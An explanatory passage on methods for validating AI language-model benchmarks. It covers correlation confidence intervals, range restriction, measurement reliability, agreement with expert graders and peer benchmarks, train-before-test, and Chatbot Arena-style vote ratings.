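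This is a good reason not to demand that a privacy benchmark agree with a test of hate speech. Benchmarks also often combine several things. In Bean and colleagues' review, 61% of the papers defined their concept as a composite, and the review recommends measuring each part separately.

But developers can use this explanation to excuse almost any result if they offer it only after their benchmark has failed to agree with others. They should name the parts beforehand and provide evidence for each one, since two measures of the same part should still agree. Narrowing "bias" to "gender bias" did not make the bias benchmarks' scores agree. A developer could divide gender bias further, for instance into stereotyped answers and unequal hiring decisions, but should then be able to point to two hiring benchmarks, preferably in different formats, that rank models in a similar order.

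## How much does a high correlation show?

Suppose the developers of a new benchmark report that its scores correlate at 0.9 with people's ratings of the same models. That figure depends on the models and the raters as well as on the quality of the benchmark. With other models or other raters, the same benchmark might have reached 0.6 or 0.97.

### Too few models

Each model is one data point in such a correlation, however many items it answered. The usual confidence interval relies on a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1:

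$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The standard error of $z$ is about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of models. The 95% interval for $z$ extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of it. Converting both ends back with $r = (e^{2z}-1)/(e^{2z}+1)$ gives the 95% interval for the correlation.

In an invented case with 8 models and a correlation of 0.90, $z$ is 1.47 and its standard error is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45. The interval for $z$ runs from 0.60 to 2.35, which converts to correlations from 0.53 to 0.98. The benchmark might therefore match people's ratings almost perfectly or only loosely. With 30 models and the same correlation, the interval for the correlation would be 0.80 to 0.95.

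Even these intervals are too narrow for many papers, because the formula treats models from the same family as independent. Researchers often use the same formula for Spearman's rho, although its true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

Real validations can be as small as the invented one. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models misuse long-term memories, compared 8 models' failure rates with human preferences, which came from 150 ratings by 6 people. It found strong correlations and concluded that the benchmark can stand in for human judgment when ranking models. That may be true, but 8 models are too few to establish it.

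Weak correlations are just as uncertain. *SlopBench* (2026) scores models on repetitive writing habits, such as opening every email the same way. If the benchmark is good, its scores should have a clearly negative correlation with ratings from public votes on which text read as cleaner. Across 18 models, the correlation was −0.115, with an interval from −0.55 to 0.37, so the study rightly draws no conclusion about whether the two are related. It calculates that narrowing the interval to ±0.30 on Fisher's scale would take about 46 models.

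*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on results collected up to January 2024. The researchers repeatedly drew random subsets of models and recalculated Kendall's tau between pairs of benchmarks. With the smallest subsets, the standard deviation of tau approached 0.25. Between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models they included.

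### Which models are included

Like separability, a correlation tends to be higher when the models differ widely in strength. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* page gives the example of METR Time Horizons, a benchmark with results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart in time rank in the same order on nearly every benchmark, which raises the correlation with other benchmarks that cover the same years. Someone choosing between this year's leading models wants to know whether the benchmarks agree within that much narrower group.

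The formula for range restriction estimates the correlation in the narrower group. If $r$ is the correlation over all models and $u$ is the standard deviation of the benchmark scores in the narrower group divided by that of all models, then

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

The formula follows from putting both measures on a scale where their standard deviation is 1. The criterion is then the sum of a part that the benchmark predicts, with a standard deviation of $r$, and random scatter with a variance of $1-r^2$. Among the leading models, the standard deviation of the predictable part shrinks to $ru$, while the variance of the scatter stays the same. Dividing $ru$ by the criterion's standard deviation among these models gives the formula.

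| Correlation over all models | With half the spread ($u = 0.5$) | With 30% of the spread ($u = 0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

A correlation of 0.95 across all the models can therefore correspond to only 0.67 among the models people are choosing between. By the same formula, if the correlation among the leading models is 0.5, adding enough weak models to triple the spread raises it to 0.87 without any change to the benchmark. These figures are a rough guide because they assume that the same straight line fits strong and weak models and that the scatter around it is constant. If there are enough leading models, it is better to calculate the correlation for them separately.

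Perlitz and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Benchmarks agreed less on the order of models with neighbouring ranks than on the order of random groups of the same size, and the difference was larger for smaller groups. They note that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models.

The choice of models can even change the sign of the correlation. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analyzed the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH correlated at about 0.5 with scores on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on long stories. The correlation was −0.635 (interval −0.71 to −0.54) in a subset of 188 models with public results for every subtask, which is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation.

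Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes in the two groups, but their figures don't support this well. Controlling for size barely changed the correlation in the subset (−0.625) and left it positive in the full population (0.32). How models got into the subset may matter more, since well-known ones are overrepresented in it. If models become well known by being good at either maths or stories, the well-known models that are weak at one will tend to be strong at the other, which alone can produce a negative correlation.

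Correlations between other pairs of benchmarks are much more stable. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) and MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.96 across all the models, and between 0.88 and 0.97 in each of seven smaller groups, including single model families and narrow size ranges. Recalculating a correlation in several groups takes little work once the scores exist, and it would have exposed the problem with MATH and MuSR.

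A correlation can also be too high because the developers computed it on the same models they used to design the benchmark. *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to write cheap substitutes for SWE-bench Verified. The agents could see the real scores of seven models and revise their tasks to match, while three other models stayed hidden until the end. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute put 14 of 20 pairs of visible models in the right order, but only 3 of the 22 pairs that included a hidden model.

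### Which reference and which coefficient

Developers can usually choose which established benchmark to compare a new one with, and the correlation can depend on that choice. Perlitz and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau between pairs of seven well-known general benchmarks, using 20 random models each time. AlpacaEval 2.0, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench are all supposed to measure similar abilities, but AlpacaEval 2.0 had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena and only 0.57 with MT-Bench, and its developers could have reported either figure.

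The choice of correlation coefficient also matters. Across many pairs of benchmarks, Perlitz and colleagues found that Pearson's $r$ was roughly $0.86\tau + 0.21$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's coefficient, so a $\tau$ of 0.70 corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.81. Some earlier work required a correlation of 0.8 whichever coefficient it used, so the same pair of benchmarks could pass with Pearson's and fail with Kendall's.

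They recommend four changes:

- Compare the benchmark with an average of all suitable references, based on how often each model beats the others.
- Use at least 10 models, chosen at random from the full range.
- Report agreement for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models as well.
- Instead of a fixed threshold, check how well other benchmarks agree with the same reference. A benchmark passes if its correlation is at most one standard deviation below their average.

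To test this advice, they measured how much the results varied with arbitrary choices of models and references. The standard deviation of the results fell from 0.31 to 0.10 when they used the averaged reference along with their rules for choosing models and the correlation coefficient.

Averaging references helps only if they measure the same concept. Sha and Zhao prove that if two benchmarks correlate at $\rho$, no positively weighted average of them can correlate with both at more than $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. For MATH and MuSR in the subset of 188 models, that limit is about 0.43, so an average of the two would be a poor reference for either.

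The pass mark is also lenient, since about 84% of existing benchmarks pass if their correlations follow a bell curve. Comparing with other benchmarks is still a good idea, because high correlations are normal. In Epoch AI's more recent data, which include models up to Opus 4.5, the median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* also found uniformly high correlations across 89 benchmarks and 32 models. A new coding benchmark that correlates at 0.7 with an established one may therefore have no more in common with it than a maths benchmark does.

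### Noise in the ratings and the scores

Noise usually makes a correlation weaker. The size of the effect depends on each measure's reliability, which here means the share of the variance in its results that comes from real differences between models. If the errors in the two measures are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{benchmark}}\,R_{\text{criterion}}}$$

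Suppose a benchmark's scores have a variance of 40 across models (a standard deviation of about 6.3 points), and each score has a standard error of 2 points, which is a variance of 4. A tenth of the variance is noise, so the reliability is 0.9. Suppose also that 50 people rate each model out of 10, and that individual ratings of the same model have a variance of 2.5. The noise variance of each model's mean rating is then 2.5/50 = 0.05. If the mean ratings have a variance of 0.25 across models, a fifth of that is noise and the reliability is 0.8. Even if the benchmark measured exactly what people value, its correlation with the mean ratings would be only about $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.8} = 0.85$.

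The same measures are less reliable for a narrower group of models, because the real differences shrink and the noise doesn't. If the true scores and true ratings of the leading models are only 30% as spread out, the reliabilities in this example fall to 0.45 and 0.26, and the ceiling on their correlation falls to 0.34. A low correlation among leading models may therefore come from noisy data rather than from the benchmark measuring the wrong concept.

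Researchers can also estimate reliability by splitting the raters in half. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) did this for people's judgments of whether images were authentic. It correlated the mean ratings of the two halves, then corrected for each half having fewer raters than the whole group. The correction turns a correlation of $h$ between the halves into a reliability of $2h/(1+h)$, so a correlation of 0.67 gives a reliability of 0.8.

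When some items have many more ratings than others, or people disagree more about them, the method in *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) is more suitable. It estimates the noise in each item's mean rating separately and subtracts the average of these estimates from the total variance. Cumlin applied it to a program that predicts how people rate the quality of speech recordings. Across all 2,500 recordings, its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.87, against a ceiling of 0.95 for a perfect predictor. On recordings with short bursts of distortion, the correlation was 0.39 and the ceiling was 0.70. Noise explains part of that drop, but the program was also much further below the ceiling.

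*SlopBench* shows how noisy a criterion can be. The study simulated its public vote with 18 equally good models, and 90% of the simulated ratings fell between 1424 and 1577. Of the 18 real ratings, 15 fell in that range, about as many as expected by chance. The real ratings contained hardly any information about the models, so no benchmark could have correlated well with them. More votes wouldn't have fixed this, because the website changed a model's rating by a similar amount after each vote, however many votes the model already had. Ratings calculated together from all the votes would become more precise as votes accumulate.

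Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates what the correlation would be without noise. With a ceiling of 0.85, an observed 0.75 becomes 0.88. But if someone underestimates both reliabilities at 0.7, the same 0.75 becomes 1.07, which is impossible for a correlation. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which corrects correlations between psychological questionnaires, caps values above 1 at 1 and warns that underestimated reliabilities inflate the corrected figures. A developer who reports a corrected correlation should report the uncorrected one too.

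A correlation can be too high if the same errors affect both measures. If people rate the same answers that the benchmark scores, a model that happens to write unusually good answers for it will score too high on both. Having people rate a fresh set of answers avoids this.

Noise in the reference also means a benchmark may be better than its correlation suggests. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for programs that learn from tables, calculates that two benchmarks drawn independently from the same pool of tasks should disagree with each other 1.4 to 2 times as often as either disagrees with the ranking from the whole pool. This reasoning applies only if the benchmark draws its tasks from the right pool.

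### Averages and single answers

A correlation across models compares the models' average scores, which can match even if the two measures disagree about most answers. Suppose three models answer the same ten questions. Experts accept the first eight answers from model A, the first six from B and the first five from C. An LLM judge accepts the last eight from A, the last six from B and the last five from C. Both give the models scores of 80%, 60% and 50%, so the correlation is 1, but the experts and the judge agree on only 8 of the 30 answers.

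Random errors have a milder version of the same effect. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's on 60% of prompts, and a judge picks the same answer as people 70% of the time, making its errors at random. The judge will pick A's answer on about 54% of prompts (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). Over 1,000 prompts, it will almost always put A ahead, even though it is wrong on about 300 of them. That is good enough for ranking these models, but not for picking the better answer to a particular question or deciding which answers to train a model on.

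Agreement on single answers doesn't guarantee agreement on averages either. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared LLM judges with 4,501 ratings of AI answers by workers with experience in the occupations the tasks came from. One judge first scored answers one at a time, then scored about five answers to the same task together, with some example ratings. With this change, its correlation with the workers' ratings of single answers rose from 0.21 to 0.26, but its correlation with their average ratings for whole occupations fell from 0.25 to 0.09. The same pattern occurred on a second set of tasks and workers.

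A likely reason is that a judge that sees five answers together mainly ranks them against each other, so its scores reflect which answer is best more than whether all five are good. After the change, differences between tasks accounted for 12% of the variation in the judge's scores, down from 30%. The occupation averages are very noisy, with an estimated reliability of 0.09, so the expected correlation even for a perfect judge is only about 0.30, not far above the original 0.25.

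### The right order with the wrong scores

Adding 20 points to every score or halving the gaps between models doesn't change any of the three correlation coefficients. Lyu and Thompson give the example of a worker who rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, on a scale where 7 means usable without edits. A judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is perfect, but the worker rated three of the summaries as usable without edits and the judge rated none that high.

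The differences were nearly as large in their data. The workers accepted 61% of the answers, while the judges accepted between 3% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 98% (Llama 3.3 70B). One version of GPT-OSS-120B accepted 78%, even though its mean rating was almost the same as the workers', because its ratings were bunched near the cutoff.

*EvalBuilder* shows the same problem with whole benchmarks. Of the five substitutes for SWE-bench Verified, the one with the best rank correlation (0.59) gave scores that were 22 points too high on average. The one with the closest scores, off by 3 points on average, had a correlation of 0.14. With ten models, Fisher's confidence interval for the 0.59 runs from −0.07 to 0.89, so even the substitute with the best correlation may not rank models better than chance.

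This matters a great deal for a claim such as "AI can do 61% of these tasks", but not to someone who only wants to know which model is best. Developers who make such claims should choose their judge by how well it reproduces that percentage. When Lyu and Thompson did so, the average error in the share of accepted answers fell from 10.5 to 5.8 percentage points, and the judges were only slightly worse at ordering answers.

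### What to report

A report of a correlation should give readers enough detail to check for these problems. An invented example:

> We tested 24 models from 11 companies and used none of them to design the benchmark. Spearman's rho between the models' benchmark scores and the mean ratings of 60 experts was 0.91 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.96). Among the eight best models, it was 0.55 (−0.25 to 0.90). An older general-knowledge benchmark had a correlation of 0.88 with the same ratings. We estimate reliabilities of 0.95 for our scores and 0.90 for the ratings, so measurement error limits the correlation we can expect to about 0.92. On single answers, our judge agreed with the experts 71% of the time, and its acceptance rate was 12 percentage points higher than theirs.

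The first correlation is close to the ceiling, but the rest of the paragraph shows that the benchmark is little help in choosing among the eight best models and may be no better than the older benchmark. The developers should also explain why they chose expert ratings as the criterion, and publish each model's score and mean rating so that readers can recalculate the correlation for the models they care about.

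## Do its rankings match experts and comparable benchmarks?

A reported agreement with experts can mean different things, depending on what the experts did. Suppose a benchmark tests legal advice. Lawyers could use ten models in their work for a month and then rank them, without seeing the benchmark. They could grade the models' answers to the benchmark's questions. Or they could read the questions and the marking scheme and confirm that both are sound before anyone runs a model.

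Only comparing the benchmark's ranking with the lawyers' ranking from the month of work tests the benchmark as a whole, because the result depends on both its questions and its scoring. This is also the most expensive option, and none of the studies below used it. Having lawyers grade answers tests only the scoring. If every question is about parking fines, the lawyers' grades can all match the benchmark's, and the ranking will still be a poor guide to how well the models give legal advice in general. Having lawyers approve the questions guards against that problem, but it can't show that better models get higher scores.

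For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), physicians wrote criteria for a good answer to each health conversation, and a language model decides whether an answer meets them. The physicians' involvement is good evidence that the criteria matter medically, but it doesn't show that the model applies them as a physician would. Physicians can also disagree about whether an answer meets the criteria, which *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines.

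### Six graders and a model judge

For *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) collected 236 open-ended questions about language, logic and literature. The questions came from seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars, who also supplied an ideal answer to each. One question is how a quoted speech by Othello shows his jealousy of Desdemona, and a good answer corrects the premise, because Othello isn't jealous yet.

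Six of the question writers graded 17 models' answers on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the 17 models, then graded answers to reworded versions of 222 of the questions, using the same marking scheme and ideal answers.

The two rankings were almost identical, with a Spearman's rho of 0.988. The humans and Sol ordered 132 of the 136 pairs of models the same way, and the four disagreements came from two swaps. The humans ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro second and GPT-5.6 Sol third, while Sol ranked itself second and Gemini third. The other swap was between two models two places apart.

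The humans and Sol graded different answers, so one lucky answer could not raise a model in both rankings. This makes their agreement more impressive. Other features of the study made agreement easier. The humans' scores ranged from 2.5% to 72.3%, so even a rough judge would order many pairs of models correctly. A mistake in an ideal answer would affect both sets of grades. Both the human graders and Sol could also see the models' names.

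Not all AI judges match human rankings this closely. When Foster and colleagues had Qwen3 14B, a much smaller model than Sol, grade the same answers, its ranking correlated with the humans' at 0.82. Qwen ranked GPT-OSS 120B second, while the humans and Sol both ranked it eleventh. One question includes a joke in which Jane asks Rob where he got a gardener's phone number, and he answers as if she meant his shirt. The joke relies on "number" also meaning an eye-catching piece of clothing. GPT-OSS explained it with a vinyl record that isn't in the question, and Qwen gave the answer full marks.

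Foster and colleagues also wanted to know which topics are hardest for the models. The human graders' scores and Sol's matched less closely on this, with a rho of 0.88 between their rankings of the 27 topics. Eleven topics have fewer than ten questions. On cognitive pragmatics, which has two, the models averaged 35% when humans graded the answers and 8% when Sol did. The benchmark is therefore better for ranking models than for diagnosing their weaknesses in narrow topics.

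These results support using Sol in place of the six graders to rank models as different as these. They aren't an outside check on the benchmark, because the graders helped write it. Other linguists could provide that check by ranking the models from their own use or by grading answers without seeing the ideal answers. The study also can't show how often linguists agree with each other, because only one person graded each answer.

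### How often do experts agree?

In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of realistic professional tasks, experts from the relevant occupation compared work by people and models on 220 tasks, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

It is tempting to read 71% as the most that any grader could reach, but the limit may be higher. Suppose that in every comparison most experts would prefer one of the two pieces of work, and that each expert sides with this majority with probability $p$. Two experts agree if both side with the majority or if neither does:

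$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.71$$

This gives $p = 0.82$. A grader that always picked the majority's choice would therefore agree with a single expert 82% of the time.

But the experts might instead all agree on 42% of the comparisons and split evenly on the rest. Two experts would then still agree 71% of the time (0.42 + 0.58/2), and no grader could do better than that. Other patterns fall between these two, so the automated grader is somewhere between 5 and 16 points short of the limit. Asking several experts to judge the same comparisons would narrow that range.

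Automated graders save a limited amount of expert time. Statistical methods can use a few expert grades to correct a model judge's biases, but when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, the best such method can at most halve the number of expert grades needed for the same precision. This limit is discussed in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay Moritz Hardt wrote for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he is a computer scientist.

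### Agreement on models and on single answers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a model can run up to five simulated experiments to identify which of 20 mechanisms a chemical reaction follows. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also grade each of four steps in the model's written reasoning from 0 to 2.

To check the judges, two researchers with chemistry expertise graded 60 pieces of reasoning, six from each of ten models, without knowing which model had written them. They graded two of the steps: designing an experiment to tell the remaining mechanisms apart, and predicting how its result would differ between the mechanisms. The table gives Spearman's correlations, with the judges' grades averaged.

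| Step | What is compared | Between the experts | Judges and expert 1 | Judges and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment design | 10 models | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Experiment design | 60 pieces of reasoning | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Prediction | 10 models | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Prediction | 60 pieces of reasoning | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

On prediction, the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. On experiment design, the correlations across models are too uncertain to show much about agreement. The interval for the correlation between the two experts runs from −0.26 to 0.91, and the interval for the judges and expert 1 also includes zero. Averaging several grades usually raises agreement, yet the experts agreed better on single pieces of reasoning than on models' average grades. With ten models and six pieces of reasoning each, this could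 easily be chance.

The judges' weakness on single pieces of reasoning is clearer. If the two experts are equally reliable and make independent errors, a noise-free judge could reach a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.73} = 0.85$ with either of them. The actual judges reached 0.41 and 0.54. Their average grades could perhaps be used to compare models, but a single grade for experiment design isn't reliable enough to trust.

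Kuroki and colleagues also measured accuracy, meaning whether a model's experiments led to the right mechanism, which can be checked without experts. When they told nine models to go through the four steps explicitly, the judges' average grades for prediction rose for all nine. Accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Models can therefore earn better grades for their reasoning without getting better results. The experts had graded only reasoning written under the original instructions, so their agreement with the judges may not extend to the new reasoning.

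### Agreement with comparable benchmarks

Comparing a benchmark with existing ones is much cheaper than hiring experts. Qian and colleagues measure this agreement with Cross-Benchmark Ranking Consistency, the average Kendall's tau between a benchmark's ranking and those of the other benchmarks in the same field:

$$\text{CBRC}_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\tau(r_i, r_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of benchmarks in the field and $r_i$ is benchmark $i$'s ranking of the models. Qian and colleagues call a value above 0.7 high and one below 0.4 low. Their 15 benchmarks ranged from 0.52 for AIME 2024 to 0.79 for ARC and SuperGPQA. Ignoring ties, AIME orders about 76% of model pairs the same way as another maths benchmark, and ARC orders about 90% the same way as another benchmark in its field.

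AIME has only 30 problems, so much of its disagreement with the other four maths benchmarks is probably noise. It also lowers their average agreement. Those four agree with each other at about 0.80 (calculated from the published averages), but two of them average only 0.70 when AIME is included.

The peers can also measure different things. The field that Qian and colleagues call "knowledge and understanding" includes the graduate-level questions of SuperGPQA, two tests of following instructions and a test of emotional intelligence. These four agree with each other at about 0.78, almost as well as the four maths benchmarks do, even though following instructions and understanding people's feelings are different skills. The 11 models differ so much in size that high consistency may mostly show that all of these benchmarks can distinguish large models from small ones.

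Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, because two benchmarks of the same skill can rank models differently because of scoring details. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test models on rating software vulnerabilities and on identifying the group behind a cyberattack. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared their rankings of the same 10 models and found a tau of 0.29 for rating vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers. The benchmarks use incompatible rules for extracting answers from the models' text, handling aliases and scoring. Applying one set of rules to both would show how much of the disagreement comes from these differences.

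### Unequal preparation

Hardt and his colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between benchmarks to the models' training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) had argued that one family of models can seem better than another merely because its developers trained it more on the kind of task being tested. Hardt compares such models to a weaker student who has crammed for an exam. If one model has been trained on maths word problems and another on trivia, a maths benchmark and a trivia benchmark will rank them in opposite orders, even if one model would be better at both after equal training.

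Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this by giving every model the same practice. For each of 24 benchmarks, they trained 61 open-weight models further on the benchmark's training questions and then tested them on separate ones. The average tau between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Equal preparation therefore halved the average share of model pairs on which two benchmarks disagreed, from about 24% to about 12%.

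Agreement also rose between benchmarks of different skills.

| Benchmarks compared | Average tau without practice | Average tau after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Both maths | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| One maths, one commonsense | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Both commonsense | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| One commonsense, one question answering | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Practice made maths look more like a separate skill. Before it, the two maths benchmarks agreed less with each other than with the commonsense benchmarks, and afterwards they agreed more with each other. The commonsense benchmarks changed in the opposite direction and ended up agreeing more with question-answering benchmarks than with one another. The first principal component explained 86% of the variation in scores after practice, up from 70%, and models trained with more computing power tended to score higher on it. Equal preparation makes rankings more consistent,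 but it doesn't generally give benchmarks the discriminant validity they lacked.

To check whether the extra training itself had pushed the models into the same order, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the original models predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. For models without instruction training, that ranking agreed with the rankings after the extra training at an average tau of 0.78, so the later order seems to reflect a quality these models already had. For instruction-trained models, the agreement was only 0.51, which Zhang and colleagues expected because instruction training tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

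Practice also teaches a model what form of answer the benchmark expects, which may explain some of the improvement. NQ-Open's average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74, and it is one of only two benchmarks in the study on which models write their own answers. If models had been losing points there for phrasing answers the wrong way, part of the earlier disagreement came from formatting rather than cramming.

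The ranking after practice is more useful to a company that will train the model further on its own data. Someone who will use the model as it is will find the ordinary ranking more useful, since a model that has practised a lot of maths may really be better at maths. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting both rankings.

The method is also hard to apply to the models people most want to compare. The largest model in the study has 14 billion parameters, many benchmarks no longer come with training questions, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to train their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses a form of practice that needs no separate training questions, which brought the rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much closer together.

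Equal practice might also change how developers behave if it became standard. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test leads to a stable outcome in which models are ranked by their underlying quality. In the paper's analysis, current benchmarks have no such stable outcome.

Hardt thinks benchmarks are much more useful for their rankings than for their scores. Image recognition models kept much the same order from one dataset to another, even though their accuracy changed. Hardt no longer expects this of language models unless the comparison corrects for how well each model was prepared for the test. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview from October, says Hardt believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. The train-before-test results justify some of that optimism,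 at least for small open-weight models.

### Would perfect agreement be good news?

If a developer rewords every question in MATH-500 and gets exactly the same ranking of models, the new benchmark would score perfectly on ranking consistency, but nobody would learn anything new about which models are good at maths. It might still be worth having, because the new questions could be cheaper to run, or because models are less likely to have seen them in training. A developer who claims to measure something that existing benchmarks miss needs the rankings to differ somewhere, and should say in advance which models they expect to change rank and why.

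Agreement is also weak evidence if the benchmarks can share an error. Two chat benchmarks whose judges both prefer long answers will tend to agree, and both will overrate wordy models, so comparing them won't reveal the bias. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* compares a benchmark that guides research to a compass. Such a benchmark can be useful without giving exact scores, but if its ordering is biased, it can lead a whole field in the wrong direction.

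Comparing a benchmark's rankings with rankings on the tasks people care about might show whether it is useful for choosing a model. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) made this comparison for commonsense benchmarks, using models with 1 billion parameters or more. Models typically moved six or seven places between a benchmark's ranking and the ranking on a practical task, and the two rankings' top three models overlapped little. A new commonsense benchmark could therefore agree well with the old ones and still be a poor tool for choosing a model.

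Experts are expensive, and they could help most where the benchmarks disagree. With 11 models and a tau of 0.52, two benchmarks order about 13 of the 55 pairs differently. The developer could show experts fresh work from both models in each of those pairs, without the models' names, and ask which is better. If the experts mostly agree with the new benchmark, it probably measures something that the old one misses. If they mostly agree with the old one, the new benchmark is probably wrong about those models. A roughly even split would suggest that many of the differences are noise, or that the models are too close for the experts to separate. The 13 pairs share some models, so they provide less evidence than 13 independent tests would.

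## Does it agree with people's votes between answers?

Experts are expensive, but many people will compare chatbots' answers without pay in exchange for free access to the models. Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a website that university researchers opened in spring 2023, collects such comparisons. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its first nine months, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a later total of over 3 million. Developers of new benchmarks often use Arena's ranking as their criterion.

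A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation for as long as they like, then picks the better answer, calls a tie or presses a button labelled "both are bad". The website shows the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it. The website chooses the two models, and pairs models of similar strength more often because it's hardest to tell which of those is better.

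### From votes to ratings

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each model a rating $R$ and predicts a vote from the difference between two ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

If A leads B by 100 points, A should win $1/(1+10^{-0.25})$, or 64%, of the votes between them. A lead of 200 points corresponds to 76% and a lead of 400 points to 91%.

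A program finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each model. If there were only two models and one won 640 of 1,000 votes, their ratings would differ by 100 points. With more models, the ratings also allow comparisons between models that were never paired in a vote. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win 76% of votes against C.

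Adding 50 points to every rating wouldn't change any of these predictions. So the ratings show which models people prefer over others, but not whether any of the answers are good.

### Building Arena-Hard-Auto

The average model in Chiang and colleagues' data had about 8,000 votes, which take time to collect. Li and colleagues, several of whom also work on the Arena, built Arena-Hard-Auto to predict the Arena's ranking without human voters. It costs about $20 per model.

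Li and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into the Arena and removed duplicates, longer conversations and any that weren't in English. A program sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy, and gave it a point for each one it had. "Yo, what up my brother" got no points, while a request for code that counts the faces in each frame of a video got all seven. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five. They picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

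A judge model, normally GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own solution, then rates its preference between the two answers on a five-point scale. It does this twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because judges can favour an answer for its position. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the 1,000 verdicts for each model into an estimated win rate against the early GPT-4.

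Li and colleagues compared the results with the Arena's English votes for 20 models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus down to Vicuna 33B and Llama 2 70B. Spearman's rho was 0.932, compared with 0.919 for AlpacaEval 2.0 and 0.899 for MT-Bench. With 20 models, the 95% interval around 0.932 is about 0.83 to 0.97, so we can't tell from these figures alone which of the three benchmarks matches the votes best.

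### Agreement with confidence

A rank correlation also ignores how certain a benchmark's order is. MT-Bench, as mentioned earlier, separated only 22.6% of the 190 pairs of models, so new questions could easily have changed much of its ranking. Li and colleagues therefore defined agreement with confidence, which gives each pair of models a mark:

- +1 if the benchmark and the votes both separate the two models and put them in the same order
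- −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders
- 0 if either one fails to separate them

The benchmark's result is the average mark over all pairs. Suppose there are ten pairs, and the benchmark and the votes both separate seven of them. If they agree on the order of six and disagree on one, the agreement is (6 − 1)/10, or 50%. In Li and colleagues' test, Arena-Hard-Auto reached 90.9%, AlpacaEval 2.0 82.5% and MT-Bench 26.6%.

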